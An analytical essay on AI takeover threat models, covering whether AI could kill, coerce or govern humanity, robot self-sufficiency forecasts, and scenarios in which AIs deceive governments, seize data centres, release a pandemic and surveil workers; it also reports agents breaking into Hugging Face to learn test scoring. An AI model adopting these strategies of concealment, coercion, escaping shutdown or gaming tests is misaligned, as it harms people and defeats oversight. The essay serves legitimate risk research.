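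Appealing to unknown methods also has a drawback, because nobody can check whether they would work. A reader who commented on the reply asked for a concrete example of a strategy that RAND had missed, and pointed out that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools. Even a weapon nobody has invented yet would have to reach every group of people at once, or else the AI would have to find the people it missed. Greater intelligence might make either task much easier, but the AI would still have to do one of them. RAND's work is therefore more useful as an account of what any extinction plan must achieve than as evidence that no plan could achieve it.

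The two sides also disagreed about what to do. Vermeer argued against halting AI development to avoid an uncertain catastrophe, because people care a lot about its benefits. He recommended research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. The Observatory thought this amounted to waiting to see what happened. It noted that the full report treats two of the three ways AI might cause a nuclear war as serious risks, and argued that such a war needs to be prevented whether or not anyone would survive it.

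### Taking control before killing

The Observatory's other argument is that an AI could take control first and bring about extinction later, by any means and over as long as it liked. RAND had asked how an AI could kill everyone directly, but people who seize power rarely begin by killing all their subjects. The Observatory gives the example of Rotterdam, which Germany bombed in May 1940. About 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. On the Observatory's figures, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population had to die for the country to lose control of its affairs.

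The percentage is misleading. German troops had overrun much of the country in four days, and the Dutch commander surrendered because Germany threatened to bomb more cities. The government had escaped to London and continued the war from there. This was coercion in Schelling's sense. It would not work on people who knew that an AI meant to kill them all, so the AI would have to keep its purpose secret.

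The occupation of the Netherlands supports the Observatory better than the surrender does. The occupiers murdered about 100,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews, and population registers kept by Dutch officials helped them find their victims. Control made killing easier, as it did for Rwanda's government. In the discussion under its reply, the Observatory added that whoever controls a population could order one part of it to kill another.

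Another reader objected that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction. Both points are fair. RAND's study doesn't establish any limit on an AI's ability to take power, so citing it as evidence against a takeover is a misuse. But if control has to come first, killing everyone cannot be an easier alternative to governing or disabling them. An AI following the Observatory's sequence would have to govern or disable people for as long as the killing took, and be able to run its own industry by the time the last workers died.

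## How long an AI would need people alive and working

RAND's last requirement for extinction was an AI that could keep going without people to maintain it. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, described the work this would involve and said when she expected AI systems to be able to do it. Her test is whether the systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

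### Keeping the power on, then building more

Electricity would be the most pressing need. Robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power stations, the transmission lines and the buildings that house the chips. Some replacements take years even when human factories are working normally. According to *Solar Storms*, an essay on the danger solar eruptions pose to power grids, manufacturers need two to four years to build a large transformer because they design each one for a particular place on a particular grid.

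At first, the AI systems could make more copies of themselves without building anything, by training smaller models to do the same work or by making their code more efficient. Once those savings ran out, they would need robots to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. To keep growing for long, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from their own factories.

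This is more than an AI would need just to outlast humanity. An AI with a large stock of chips and spare parts might keep some copies running for years without making any new chips.

An AI that knew how to do the work would also need enough robots to do it. If people still did most of the maintenance in power stations, the AI might have too few robots to take over when those people died. Cotra doubts that such a shortage would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would hurry to automate anything that AI could do.

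In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later divided the transition into stages by what would happen to output if people stopped working. If everyone stopped farming now, farm output would fall by 100 per cent, however good the tractors were. At *adequacy*, machines alone would produce something, though perhaps very little. At *parity*, losing the AI systems would slow production more than losing the people would. At *supremacy*, production would rise if people left, because they would only get in the way, as they already do in chess.

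An AI that could barely run its own industry might survive the death of every human, but it would lose most of its output. It would therefore have a reason to keep people working long after it could survive without them.

### Five years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, disagreed with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a discussion in the magazine Asterisk. He gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving, with a median estimate of 50 years.

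Lee's pessimism comes largely from watching machines that worked well in trials take years to spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They seemed to need no major breakthrough, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Their maker has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the last fraction of a per cent would take.

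Cotra agrees that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but suspects the problem is mostly the AI that controls them. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. Others reply that robots might manage with different senses, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar because their cameras see less well than eyes.

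Lee's doubts about robots' dexterity look weaker than they did, but his doubts about their durability have held up well. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the best robot hands now match or surpass human ones, but building a robot that can repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years remains much harder than building one that can do it once. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that Tesla recently raised production of its humanoid, Optimus, about tenfold but still could not make the robots reliably in large numbers. 24tv.ua's *Працівники Tesla не хочуть навчати роботів, які можуть їх замінити* adds that workers fit more than 100 small parts into the hands and forearms manually, and that some robots need repair almost as soon as they are finished.

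### How fast could robots multiply?

Denain and Rivière estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrusted the trend because the numbers were tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output has kept growing quickly. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) cites a count of more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, which suggests roughly 55,000 for the year.

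Few of these robots do industrial work. More than 60 per cent of the roughly 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the important human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. The table shows when the total built would pass 100 million if output grew steadily from 55,000 in 2026, ignoring robots that wear out.

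| Output doubles every | Total passes 100 million in |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2032 |
| 12 months | 2036 |
| 24 months | 2045 |

The first two dates would fit Cotra's forecast and the third would fit Lee's, so a modest disagreement about growth rates can produce a large one about dates. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* reports that the research firm IDC forecasts shipments of 750,000 robots in 2030, which implies growth slightly slower than doubling every year.

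Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They thought factories could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible. The main bottleneck would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Existing supplies would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. These estimates assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion. They also leave out robots that help build other robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

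Durability matters as much as output, because the number of robots in service eventually settles at yearly output multiplied by average working life. Factories that made 10 million robots a year could sustain 100 million if each lasted ten years, but only 5 million if each lasted six months. Frequent repairs would also use up human or robotic labour that could otherwise build more robots.

Lee doubts that demand will push humanoids this far. For most factory tasks, a simpler robot bolted to the floor can do 90 per cent of the job more cheaply, while a person carries parts to it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Such an economy could be enormously productive and still stop if the people left.

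### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of that knowledge exists only in their heads.

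Cotra had two answers. Companies might already have trained AI systems to do this work because automating it was profitable. Or the systems might learn well enough to read the manuals, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second answer assumes that the systems could survive their early mistakes. An AI with years of spare chips could, but one whose power supply was failing might not have time to learn.

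Lee also questioned the profit motive, since replacing a chip plant's staff would save their salaries but might not make the plant run faster. Cotra replied that TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, can't supply as many as AI companies want. Collier pointed out that a shortage of trained staff also makes it hard to open plants in the United States. Lee accepted that more plants would be profitable but suspected that the need for unwritten expertise was holding them back.

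The incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain. Collier asked who would bother to automate production of the thousands of minor components that chipmaking and power generation also need. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on those jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from one broad body of training data. There is some evidence for this. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint with a robotic arm. But a source quoted by 24tv.ua says that Tesla's robots still need programming for specific tasks in controlled settings.

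Cotra also thinks AI might bypass humanoid robots. Systems much more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee would not rule this out, but he thought it might take decades. He compared the human body to a bird. Engineers can build an airliner, he said, but have no idea how to build something that lands on a branch and runs on so little energy. Cotra's forecast could still be right even if Lee is right about robots, because evidence about humanoids has little bearing on this route.

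### What would change their minds?

For the next two or three years, Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids produced. If the hands were bad, she would also want to know why. If a company could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls with experience. She would push her dates back if general-purpose robot software stagnated.

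Lee would also watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily people could repair them. He would take a rapid rise in numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots' hands were still poor, because factories could adapt their machines to clumsy robots by fitting bigger knobs. By that standard, the evidence from 2026 counts somewhat against him. Shipments have risen sharply, and IDC found that the average price fell from $37,000 to $29,600, according to Yeniçağ. But most of the robots have not yet been shown to be worth their cost.

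Cotra and Lee would interpret the spread of specialised robots differently. Cotra would count any machine that took over part of the work of making and powering AI as progress towards AI not needing people. If robotics advanced quickly but produced few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

Cotra most wants a map of every step in that work, showing which ones people do. She could use it to estimate how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, and to track that number over time. Nobody has published such a map. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

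### How quickly would industry decay?

People debating AI takeover online disagree about how long AI systems could keep running if human workers vanished or society fell apart. Sceptics of a quick takeover say that power grids would fail within days, and that robots and generators would break down within weeks or months without spare parts and deliveries. They think AI would have to automate much of the economy beforehand, which would take time and give people a chance to notice.

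Their opponents imagine that everyone is dead and one AI as clever as a great scientist is running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots it steers remotely. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and either robot could repair the other. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty houses, and each chip and panel together could run another copy of the AI. Making new chips might take a very long time, but nobody would be left to interrupt, and the AI could use slow, simple methods that no company would find profitable.

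One prominent sceptic, who had been thinking of an AI that needed the grid, conceded that an AI in this position could rebuild, though painfully slowly. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much computing power a very capable AI would use. An AI that could run on one chip might get by on scavenging, but a few rooftop panels could not power a large data centre, so the sceptics' deadlines would apply to an AI that needed one.

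The thought experiment also assumes that every human is already dead. An AI that had only disabled society would have to scavenge among survivors who wanted the same solar panels and had good reason to smash its robots.

### Governing part of humanity

Until AI systems are self-sufficient, a successful attack on humanity could harm them nearly as much as a failed one. Killing everyone, or disabling society too thoroughly, would stop the mines, ports and factories that keep data centres running. To survive, an AI would have to leave some people able to work and make sure they did, which would mean governing part of humanity.

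It could try to do this through pay, deception or force. An employer can pay people without governing them, but wages are worth earning only if shops have food and people trust the money. An AI that held effectively all power would have to maintain both, or let a human government do so under its direction.

An AI might keep people working for a while by hiding that it was in charge, since a technician who receives a repair order on a screen seldom asks who wrote it. Deception would become difficult once the AI had openly attacked anyone. Force does not require hiding who is in charge, but as Schelling pointed out, workers who expect to die either way have no reason to obey. Workers building the robots meant to replace them would have particular cause to worry. Even without a threat to their lives, Tesla employees have been unwilling to help train robots that might take their jobs, according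 to 24tv.ua.

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on people for essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects in this way, and many kept power for decades. Cotra also points out that an AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needed. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before introducing safety measures.

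### How many workers, and how many guards?

In the Asterisk debate, Cotra asked Lee to picture a future in which millions of robots did nearly all the physical work that AI systems needed, and people only filled the gaps. These people might be unskilled, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that such a society could be possible a decade or more before AI systems became fully self-sufficient, though he hoped people would refuse to live in it.

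Cotra suggested that an AI might need only thousands of human workers, but Lee thought it would need tens of millions, and later said that he did not know whether the figure was millions or hundreds of millions. He argued that people would be needed in many different places. Even if a robot can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1 per cent, and other people have to be wherever a cable needs replacing up a pole or in a crawl space.

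The table applies the ratio that analysts used for Iraq, 20 guards per thousand people, first to the workers alone and then to the workers plus two dependants each.

| Workers needed | Guards for the workers alone | Guards with two dependants per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 100 million | 2 million | 6 million |

Guarding 10 million workers would take slightly more people than the United States had in Iraq at the height of the surge. Even 2 million guards would be about an eightieth of the 164 million needed to govern the whole world at the same ratio. If the workers were as compliant as Germans under American occupation, 22,000 guards might be enough for 10 million workers.

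These figures are incomplete. The ratio was meant for whole populations, so families belong in the calculation. So do the people who would grow the workers' food, treat their illnesses and maintain their water supply, along with their own families. Lee's estimate may already include some of these people, because he was considering jobs across the whole economy.

Guards would be less effective if the workers were spread across many sites. If 10 million people worked at 10,000 sites, each site would have 1,000 workers and 20 guards. If the guards were human and worked 40-hour weeks, only about five would be on duty at a time to watch the workers and keep out anyone who came to free them. Drones can already watch people, and Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16 million were produced in 2025, a thousand times the number of humanoid robots. An AI might therefore have enough machines to watch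 its workers long before it had enough to replace them.

Preventing sabotage would be harder than keeping order in a town, because the AI would need unwilling engineers to work carefully. Germany used concentration camp prisoners to build V-2 rockets, and some prisoners damaged the parts even though the SS hanged suspected saboteurs. An AI might inspect work much more closely than the SS could, but the jobs it needed people for would be the ones its machines did badly.

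The fewer people an AI needed, the more easily it could guard or bribe them. Cotra thinks that once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could matter a great deal in a takeover. But each of them would then be harder to replace. If 200 people maintained the only plant that made a vital part, a strike by all of them could do more damage than a walkout by 100,000 teachers did in Myanmar.

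## Three written scenarios and the order in which they govern, disable and kill

Anyone who writes a detailed takeover story has to decide how the AI gets its workers and when it can do without them. In Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay, an early source for much of this argument, AI systems build up strength from a protected base. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an AI works through the American government and kills people only after robots have replaced them. The AI in Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* wrecks society first and then has to rebuild industry.

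These scenarios are arguments in story form, and a story is not evidence that its events could happen. Stories are useful because the writer has to settle practical matters, such as who builds the factories, that they could skip in a general argument. Eli Lifland, who helped to write *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth offering even when each is unlikely. Added detail quickly makes a story improbable. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole plot has about an 11 per cent chance. However, one implausible step does not refute the general claim, because another route might lead to the same result.

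### Karnofsky's protected base

Earlier writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that an AI far more intelligent than people could win through its inventions. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems no cleverer than skilled humans could win through their numbers. He supposed that training the first such system would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used in training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. He treated this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money and rent more computers.

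People could respond by switching the computers off. Karnofsky accepts that people could also attack the sites with most of the servers and greatly reduce the number of copies of the AI systems if their hostility became obvious. The AI systems would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. Human allies might own it for them, or a government might agree to protect it.

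A base like this does not require an empire. States have usually wanted land and subjects for food, taxes and recruits, whereas software needs chips, electricity and a building to keep them in, and can add to its numbers by getting more chips. Karnofsky compares the base to a small country dangerous enough to make larger ones hesitate before attacking. It would not have to defeat the larger countries at this stage, let alone govern them.

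In Schelling's terms, that protection would be coercion, and it would work only if other governments thought leaving the base alone was safer than attacking it. Karnofsky expects they might, because they could see the AI systems gathering resources but would not know how far the systems meant to go. The precedents are mixed for the AI. Doubt about Saddam's weapons helped to bring on the invasion of Iraq, but nobody has invaded North Korea since it acquired nuclear weapons.

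The base might have to be bigger than Karnofsky suggests. He thought a huge population of AI systems could fit into a relatively small space, possibly underground. On his figures, one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, could run about ten copies. It draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment. Running 300 million copies would take 30 million of these chips and about 42 gigawatts, more than Ukraine's dispatchable power plants could supply before the invasion. A 100-megawatt site could run about 700,000 copies. Chips of the 2030s will probably need much less power for the same work, but with present hardware, most of the copies would have to run in ordinary data centres that people could still shut down.

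In Karnofsky's main version, people have put AI systems to work throughout the economy. The systems mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to win together, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks. They join in once the AIs' base is strong enough to go on the offensive. People could still shut down the copies they caught, but they would lose the use of their own servers and robots.

He also considers a world that keeps advanced AI to a small share of its computers. A single escaped system could then copy itself onto a great deal of unused hardware. This version needs fewer AI systems at the start, but they would have to gather resources without millions of copies already working in companies and armies.

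Until the base could make its own chips and spare parts, it would also need to trade with the outside world, so a blockade might defeat it even if an assault would fail. Karnofsky does not discuss this. His argument ends when the AI systems are strong enough to beat everyone, so it leaves open whether they would then rule people.

### How does the AI in AI 2027 take power?

*AI 2027* gives much more detail about who does what. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings, and in the "race" ending, nobody stops the AI.

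The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. In October 2027 a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using a model that the company's researchers suspect of working against them, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The model designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to it rather than to the company. By December, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still cut its power. Instead, it makes itself useful to members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, who come to rely on its advice, and it gradually steers them towards giving it more to do.

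Kokotajlo and colleagues think this part of the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they avoid claiming that a very intelligent AI could talk anybody into anything. The same officials still give the orders and everyone goes on obeying them, so no soldier has to guess which side will win, which is the problem Singh found in human coups.

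Agent-5 gets its factories in 2028 by warning the US military about Chinese weapons, while its Chinese counterpart gives Beijing the same warning about America. Both governments set up special zones with few regulations. People who have lost their jobs to AI take well-paid work there, building what the AI tells them to through phones and smart glasses. They resemble the workers with earpieces in Cotra's thought experiment, except that they have volunteered. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

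In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor serves the two AIs, though people believe it will serve the two countries. By then most people are no longer economically useful. Leaders still go to their offices as if they were in charge, and the public lives comfortably on a government income. In mid-2030, when people are taking up land that the robot economy could use, the AI kills nearly all of them and its machines hunt down the survivors.

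The AI therefore governs before it kills, but so lightly that few people notice. It never needs anything like the 164 million guards that occupying the world might take, because people keep obeying their own governments. By the time it attacks, it has met RAND's requirements for extinction, including the hardest one, an industry that runs without people.

It builds that industry fast. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than 200 times the number of humanoids that manufacturers will probably ship in 2026. That rate also exceeds the highest that Denain and Rivière thought plausible for even two years later, although they assumed human managers would run the expansion.

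Kokotajlo and colleagues defend their growth rate with comparisons. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, but a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and some plants and insects double in weeks. They infer that a robot economy run by very intelligent AI could double within a year, and eventually much faster. The car factory comparison leaves out most of the work, because the factory gets its steel, glass and electronics from elsewhere, and the mines and mills that supply them would have to double too. Insects show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not how soon anyone could build a machine that reproduces that fast.

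If output doubled once a year from the end of 2028, the zones would have made about 35 million robots by mid-2030, or roughly one for every 230 people. The story assumes faster growth. Cotra and Lee's disagreement over self-sufficient AI matters to this ending because an AI that killed its workers too early would also lose its industry.

### Would the defenders have powerful AI too?

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the story gives all the new technology to the attacker. Kokotajlo (2025) quotes and answers Buterin's main points in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit the world's buildings with protection against disease. He thought an attack would then be unlikely to wipe people out cleanly, but that even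 a failed one would be extremely dangerous.

Buterin also wanted people to have AI systems that ran on their own devices and were loyal to them. He preferred defences that make everyone harder to harm, rather than a central authority that watches for threats, because a powerful AI could take over that authority and use it to attack.

Kokotajlo agreed that prepared defenders could defeat any particular method of attack if they had a loyal AI of similar strength and a technology company behind it. In the race ending, the defenders have neither. The most powerful AIs are all misaligned and have made a deal with each other, and people would rely on those same AIs to design and build the defences. A loyal AI six months behind might still lose. He conceded that a real attack would probably look more like a messy war than the quick killing in the story. He and his co-writers had been under pressure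 to keep the story short and simple. He also agreed that defenders would have more time to prepare if AI progress were slower.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, was more optimistic in the discussion below the post. He thought a six-month lag in AI might not matter much, because new equipment takes years to install whoever designs it. He also suggested that OpenBrain's employees test their AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI had missed, the employees would have a reason to suspect the AI.

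Kokotajlo doubted that the employees would agree on what such a gap meant. He compared them to the public today, who may not want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power but cannot agree on whether its behaviour is sinister or merely not what they would prefer. Lukas Finnveden, another of the coup report's writers, thought the employees would have much more leverage over their AI than the public has over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if the employees were united in their suspicion.

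Buterin is probably right that killing everyone would be very hard against opponents with comparable AI, but Kokotajlo is right that the people in his story have no such AI left by 2030. The race ending therefore depends less on the final attack than on events in 2027 and 2028, when one misaligned AI wins the government's trust and no loyal competitor catches up.

Having several misaligned AIs would not necessarily save anyone. Finnveden expected them to join forces against humanity and divide the gains, as they do in the story. Another commenter thought that one might get a better deal by siding with people against the others. A third replied that once people stopped being useful, they would have no way to enforce that deal.

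### Is the world following the AI 2027 timetable?

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, has checked its predictions several times. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. By August, the organisation put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, AI would reach a milestone called Automated Coder in mid-2027, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

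AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his co-writers had already added a note to the scenario explaining that they considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI when they released it, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

The story's clearest miss for 2026 concerns China. Beijing begins merging the country's AI companies into one national effort by the middle of the year, but AI Futures Project judged in August that this had probably not happened. The prediction matters to the ending because the AI uses fear of the Chinese programme to get into the American armed forces.

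By November, observers disagreed about whether progress was speeding up. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi reported that the forecasters had shortened their timelines again and that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He found that the length of real research tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI had grown much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had projected.

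These measurements concern software and the companies that make it. If everything in the story ran at 75 per cent speed from April 2025, the killing would come around spring 2032 instead of mid-2030. But robot factories and the capture of a government may not keep pace with coding, and whether the AI could do without people depends on them.

### Clymer's story: collapse first

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published his story in February 2025. He calls it his "worst nightmare", though he says it is neither a prediction nor pure fantasy. In the story, an AI called U3 secretly takes control of its developer's data centres and spreads to computers in other countries. Unlike Agent-5, U3 has no trusted place in governments or armies, and in August 2026 people still outnumber robots by a million to one. Meanwhile, rival AI systems, some of them loyal to people, are getting stronger.

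U3 decides that it cannot wait for generals and company directors to hand over control. It will bring humanity down to its own level of physical strength, then rebuild faster than anyone else. Clymer's premise that humans outnumber robots by a million to one has held up well. That ratio implies about 8,000 robots. Manufacturers shipped more than 50,000 humanoids in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, but few of them do industrial work.

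In the summer of 2026 (the story's exact dates conflict), U3 tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up much of their conventional weaponry. It then causes a pandemic. Recruits it has protected from the disease come to work at bases it has already prepared on every major continent. As governments start to fail, it offers them the means to survive if they surrender. Russia accepts. The United States and China ignore the offer and fight on, but they can no longer repair or replace their equipment, while U3's factories produce more every day. By January 2027, only 3 per cent of humanity is alive.

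In Schelling's terms, the pandemic is brute force and the offer of surrender is coercion. The offer partly fails because some leaders do not believe that an AI killing their people will spare them if they comply.

Halfway through, Clymer interrupts the story to admit that he found this part hard to write. He was 22, had not studied biology seriously since school, and was trying to think of a plan for something far more intelligent than himself. He didn't want to say only that U3 would find a way, which he dismissed as a "superintelligence of the gaps". He expects his guesses are badly wrong. Like the critics of RAND's study, he thinks a real AI might find a better plan, but he at least gives readers steps to question.

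After the collapse, U3 governs the people it needs much more harshly than Agent-5 does. It monitors its workers everywhere with cameras and microphones, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears. Its soldiers collect survivors from abandoned towns. By 2029 it is building nuclear power stations, and by 2031 it has more robots than human workers and no longer needs the workers.

U3 could then kill the survivors, but it spares them because it has kept a trace of the morality its developers taught it and keeping them alive takes few resources. It houses them in large glass domes, with gardens and friendly robot servants, that protect them from the contaminated, overheating world outside. Some become happy again, while others never recover from their grief or from having no say in the future. Because the air outside could kill them, U3 can keep humanity confined and permanently disabled without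 giving many orders.

### Could U3's industry survive the collapse?

One reader commented that 3 per cent of humanity could not maintain all the industry that U3 needed, so the AI would soon stop working. The number of survivors alone doesn't establish this, since 3 per cent of 8.2 billion people is 246 million, several times the tens of millions on whom Cotra thinks today's AI systems depend. But the survivors in the story are scattered and starving, and many of the people with the necessary skills would be dead.

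Rare skills would be the most likely to vanish. If ten people know how to do a job and each has a 3 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. If a hundred people know it, the chance rises to 95 per cent. An industry that needed five separate skills, each known to only ten different people, would have about a 1 in 800 chance of keeping all five.

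U3 does not have to leave this to chance, because it chooses whom to protect. It also stocks its bases with machinery beforehand and may know how to do many of the jobs itself. Yet in Clymer's scenario it recruits criminal groups and cult leaders because they are easy to manipulate. It would have done better to protect power engineers and chipmakers, though they might have been harder to manipulate.

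U3's computers are another weak point. Before the attack, U3 does much of its thinking in its developer's data centres, which presumably draw power from the public grid. Repair crews like Ukraine's could not keep that grid running, because most of them would be dead or in hiding. U3's secret computers amount to about 10,000 H100s, which would need only around 14 megawatts, and generators could supply that while fuel lasted. On Karnofsky's figures, those chips could run 100,000 human-level workers. U3 could therefore still think, but it might lose most of its computing power just as it went to war with the surviving armies. The bases hold more AI hardware, but the amount isn't given in the story.

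The recovery looks less plausible than mere survival. Nuclear power stations have usually taken more than five years to build, even with a whole industrial economy to support the work, yet U3 is constructing several within about two years of losing 97 per cent of the world's people. However, it would not need new chips so soon, because it could take old ones from abandoned data centres and run them for years, as in the debate about an AI that lives by scavenging.

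For its plan to work, U3 must also recover faster than its rivals. Their data centres would lose power too, but any rival that had prepared in a similar way could become dangerous. The gamble makes sense only for an AI that expects to lose if it waits. Agent-5 has reason to wait, because its chances improve every month that people keep trusting it.

### What the order depends on

| | Cold Takes | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Clymer |
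|---|---|---|---|
| Control before the open attack | A protected base, with copies at work elsewhere | A company, then governments, armies and robot factories | Data centres and hidden bases |
| Time of the attack | When the AIs are strong enough to win | Mid-2030 | Summer 2026 |
| Most human labour needed until | Not specified | About 2029 | About 2031 |
| Treatment of people | Killed, enslaved or contained | Governed, then nearly all killed | Most killed, survivors governed and then confined |

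Agent-5 attacks late and has the easier fight, but it has to keep people's trust for two and a half years after it could first have tried a coup, and discovery early in that period could ruin the plan. U3 attacks early, which gives people less time to find it out, but it then has to feed and guard workers in a ruined world for four more years. Both have to direct human labour before they get a robot industry. Agent-5 does so through wages and a government that people accept, which requires far fewer resources than U3's surveillance and soldiers.

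Real AI systems have done nothing on this scale. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how their test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence. But the agents' aim was narrow, and breaking into one company does not show that they could defend a base, direct a government or rebuild an industry.

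## Would an AI that had won leave people alive?

In Clymer's story, U3 could kill the last survivors but builds domes for them instead. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 kills people even though it has just as little to fear from them. Writers on AI risk have argued for years about which ending is more likely. The answer bears on whether a takeover could stop once people were disabled, or whether the AI would have reasons to go on and kill them.

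Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. It would still have a use for energy, and there is a lot of energy in living things and far more in the sun. If the AI took most of the sun's output, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if the AI never attacked anybody.

Soares's other argument is that living people could endanger the AI. People who had built one superintelligence, meaning an AI better than the best humans at every mental task, could build another, and the second might be able to threaten the first. The AI could try to watch people closely enough to catch any such project, but they would try hard to fool it. Soares thought killing them would be much easier. One commenter objected that a superintelligence would be far better than people at building its own successors,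 and so had more to fear from those. Another replied that it could have both problems.

Paul Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the probability was more like 50 per cent than 99 per cent. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. The main drawback of sparing people would be delay, because an AI that expanded its industry at full speed would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month. Some distant galaxies would move out of reach during that month as the universe expanded, but the AI could still reach nearly all the others.

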